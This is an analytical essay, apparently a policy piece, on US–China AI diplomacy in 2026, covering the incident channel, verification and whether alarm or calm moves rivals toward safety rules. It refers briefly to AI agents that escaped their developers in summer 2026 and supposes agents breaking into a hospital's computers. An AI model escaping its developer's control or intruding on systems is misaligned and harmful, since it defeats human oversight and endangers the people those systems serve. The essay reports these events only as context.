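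Trump's remark sounds alarmed, but the very friendly meeting he had the day before could also have prompted it. So could pressure at home from voters who opposed new data centres and from a series of technology outages, which had led him to replace his cyber director.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. After the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, had described three possible subjects in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The first is a shared definition of a major risk. The second is rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that doesn't report them. The third is a wider framework that gives China and other countries more of a say. A Chinese source close to the negotiations said the September talks had been too short to settle such details.

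Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before the planned meeting, suggested discussing what developers must do before they release a system, a subject that affects them more directly. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

Relations were already less friendly by then. On 30 November the American government warned its companies that doing business in China had become much riskier, and the Chinese government accused it of "malicious smearing". Trump and Xi were still expected to meet again in Miami in December.

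### Why nobody agreed to slow down

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. In September, David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, gave the administration's clearest argument against such a limit. He said China had already rejected a slowdown, and that its promises would be worthless anyway because nobody could check them. He argued that the United States could verify what the Soviet Union did with its nuclear weapons, but with AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

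Verification was a serious obstacle during the Cold War too. In early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year to check for secret underground nuclear tests, which can look like earthquakes from a distance. The Soviets would accept no more than three. The negotiators avoided the problem by banning only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

A similar approach to AI might limit the size of data centres, which outsiders can see. But such a limit wouldn't stop developers from finding better methods or using their best models internally to design the next ones. So Sacks is mostly right about a limit on speed, at least without inspectors inside the companies.

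His argument is much weaker against a promise to report incidents. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American hospital's computers, the Americans might well discover the break-in themselves and would notice if Beijing said nothing. Each honest report would also give the other side some reason to trust the next one.

Better verification wouldn't have been enough. Trump thought the United States was at least a year ahead of China and wanted to keep that lead. A president with that aim would refuse a limit on the speed of AI development even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly.

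Beijing suspects that safety talks are a way of containing China, and it has some grounds for this. The Treasury leads the AI dialogue, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip restrictions of 16 November. Amodei's September essay likewise asks for China's cooperation and for measures to hold the country back. Before the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian posted that serious talks could begin only once the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies.

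Chinese distrust of American safety proposals predates the debate about AI. Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* that China had refused American proposals for military hotlines "even in better times in the relationship". Her Chinese counterparts said the Americans should offer something valuable in return for a hotline, such as dropping the subject of Taiwan. They also made a risk compensation argument, that safety measures would encourage the Americans to behave more dangerously. A government that believes this may prefer its rival to remain somewhat afraid.

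Flournoy's account is good evidence that fairly calm relations don't lead to safety measures by themselves. China's acceptance of an AI incident channel in 2026 suggests that something had changed, and fear of AI is a plausible explanation. Alternatively, the new channel may matter less to Beijing because it leaves Chinese forces free to act as they like around Taiwan.

### Does alarm need calm?

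The table sets the main episodes in AI diplomacy beside the state of relations and the level of alarm at the time.

| When | Relations | Alarm about AI | What the governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Better than in early 2023 | Mainly American | Nothing |
| November 2024, Peru | Similar | No new scare | To keep AI out of nuclear command |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | Calmer, under a trade truce | Low in both governments | Nothing |
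| May 2026, Beijing | Calmer, with a presidential visit | High in both, after Mythos | To pursue a dialogue |
| September 2026, Washington | Warm | High in both, after more incidents | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Warm between the leaders, with new chip restrictions | High in both | A spoken understanding on military AI and a promise of guardrails |

If alarm alone drives safety measures, rivals should adopt them after scares, whether relations are good or bad, and adopt none in quiet periods. Most of the entries in the table fit this pattern. The nuclear understanding of November 2024 is an exception, though it required little of the governments. Alarm also explains why the governments chose an incident channel in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped that summer.

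But both governments were alarmed only when they were already on good terms, so the table can't show what alarm would have done if they had been enemies. An episode from outside AI suggests that alarm might have done very little. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and the incident worried people in both countries. Beijing then refused to take a call from the American defence secretary, which made communication harder when it was most useful.

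In the balloon incident, unlike with Mythos, each government blamed the other for the danger. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev were bitter enemies and blamed each other too, but they kept exchanging letters, and Kennedy's brother met the Soviet ambassador in secret. They also had test ban talks to return to after the crisis. Contact therefore seems to matter more than friendliness, although hostile governments often break off contact.

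Alarm can also deepen a rivalry, and a scare should then lead to tighter controls and more money for the race. There is evidence for this too. Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. The chip restrictions came in the same week as the talk of guardrails. But fear of AI was probably not the only cause of the restrictions, which came after Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent.

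Alarm seems to bring rivals together when they fear the technology itself, but fear of each other's use of it seems to drive them apart. Mythos caused both kinds of fear. An AI agent that escapes from its developer is a better subject for agreement, because the developer's own government doesn't want it loose either.

The record best fits the view that alarm leads rivals to adopt safety measures when they are already in contact. Calm keeps officials talking, so they can act when something alarms them, but it doesn't seem to make them act on its own. The evidence is thin, since it comes from six episodes and the American president changed partway through them.

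Leaders may also be more willing to talk when they believe their own side is safely ahead. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks. Trump put the lead at one to two years, while ChinaTalk's December estimate was six or seven months. If Trump believed the lower figure, he might be less willing to talk, even if his worries about AI and his liking for Xi did not change.

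Waiting for alarm is also a dangerous way to get safety rules, because nobody can ensure that a scare will be bad enough to frighten both governments but small enough for them to recover from. Kitsch Liao, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, expects deadly mistakes with military AI to continue until a catastrophic one "forces everyone to reconsider". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. None of those results required any developer to test a system for longer before using it.
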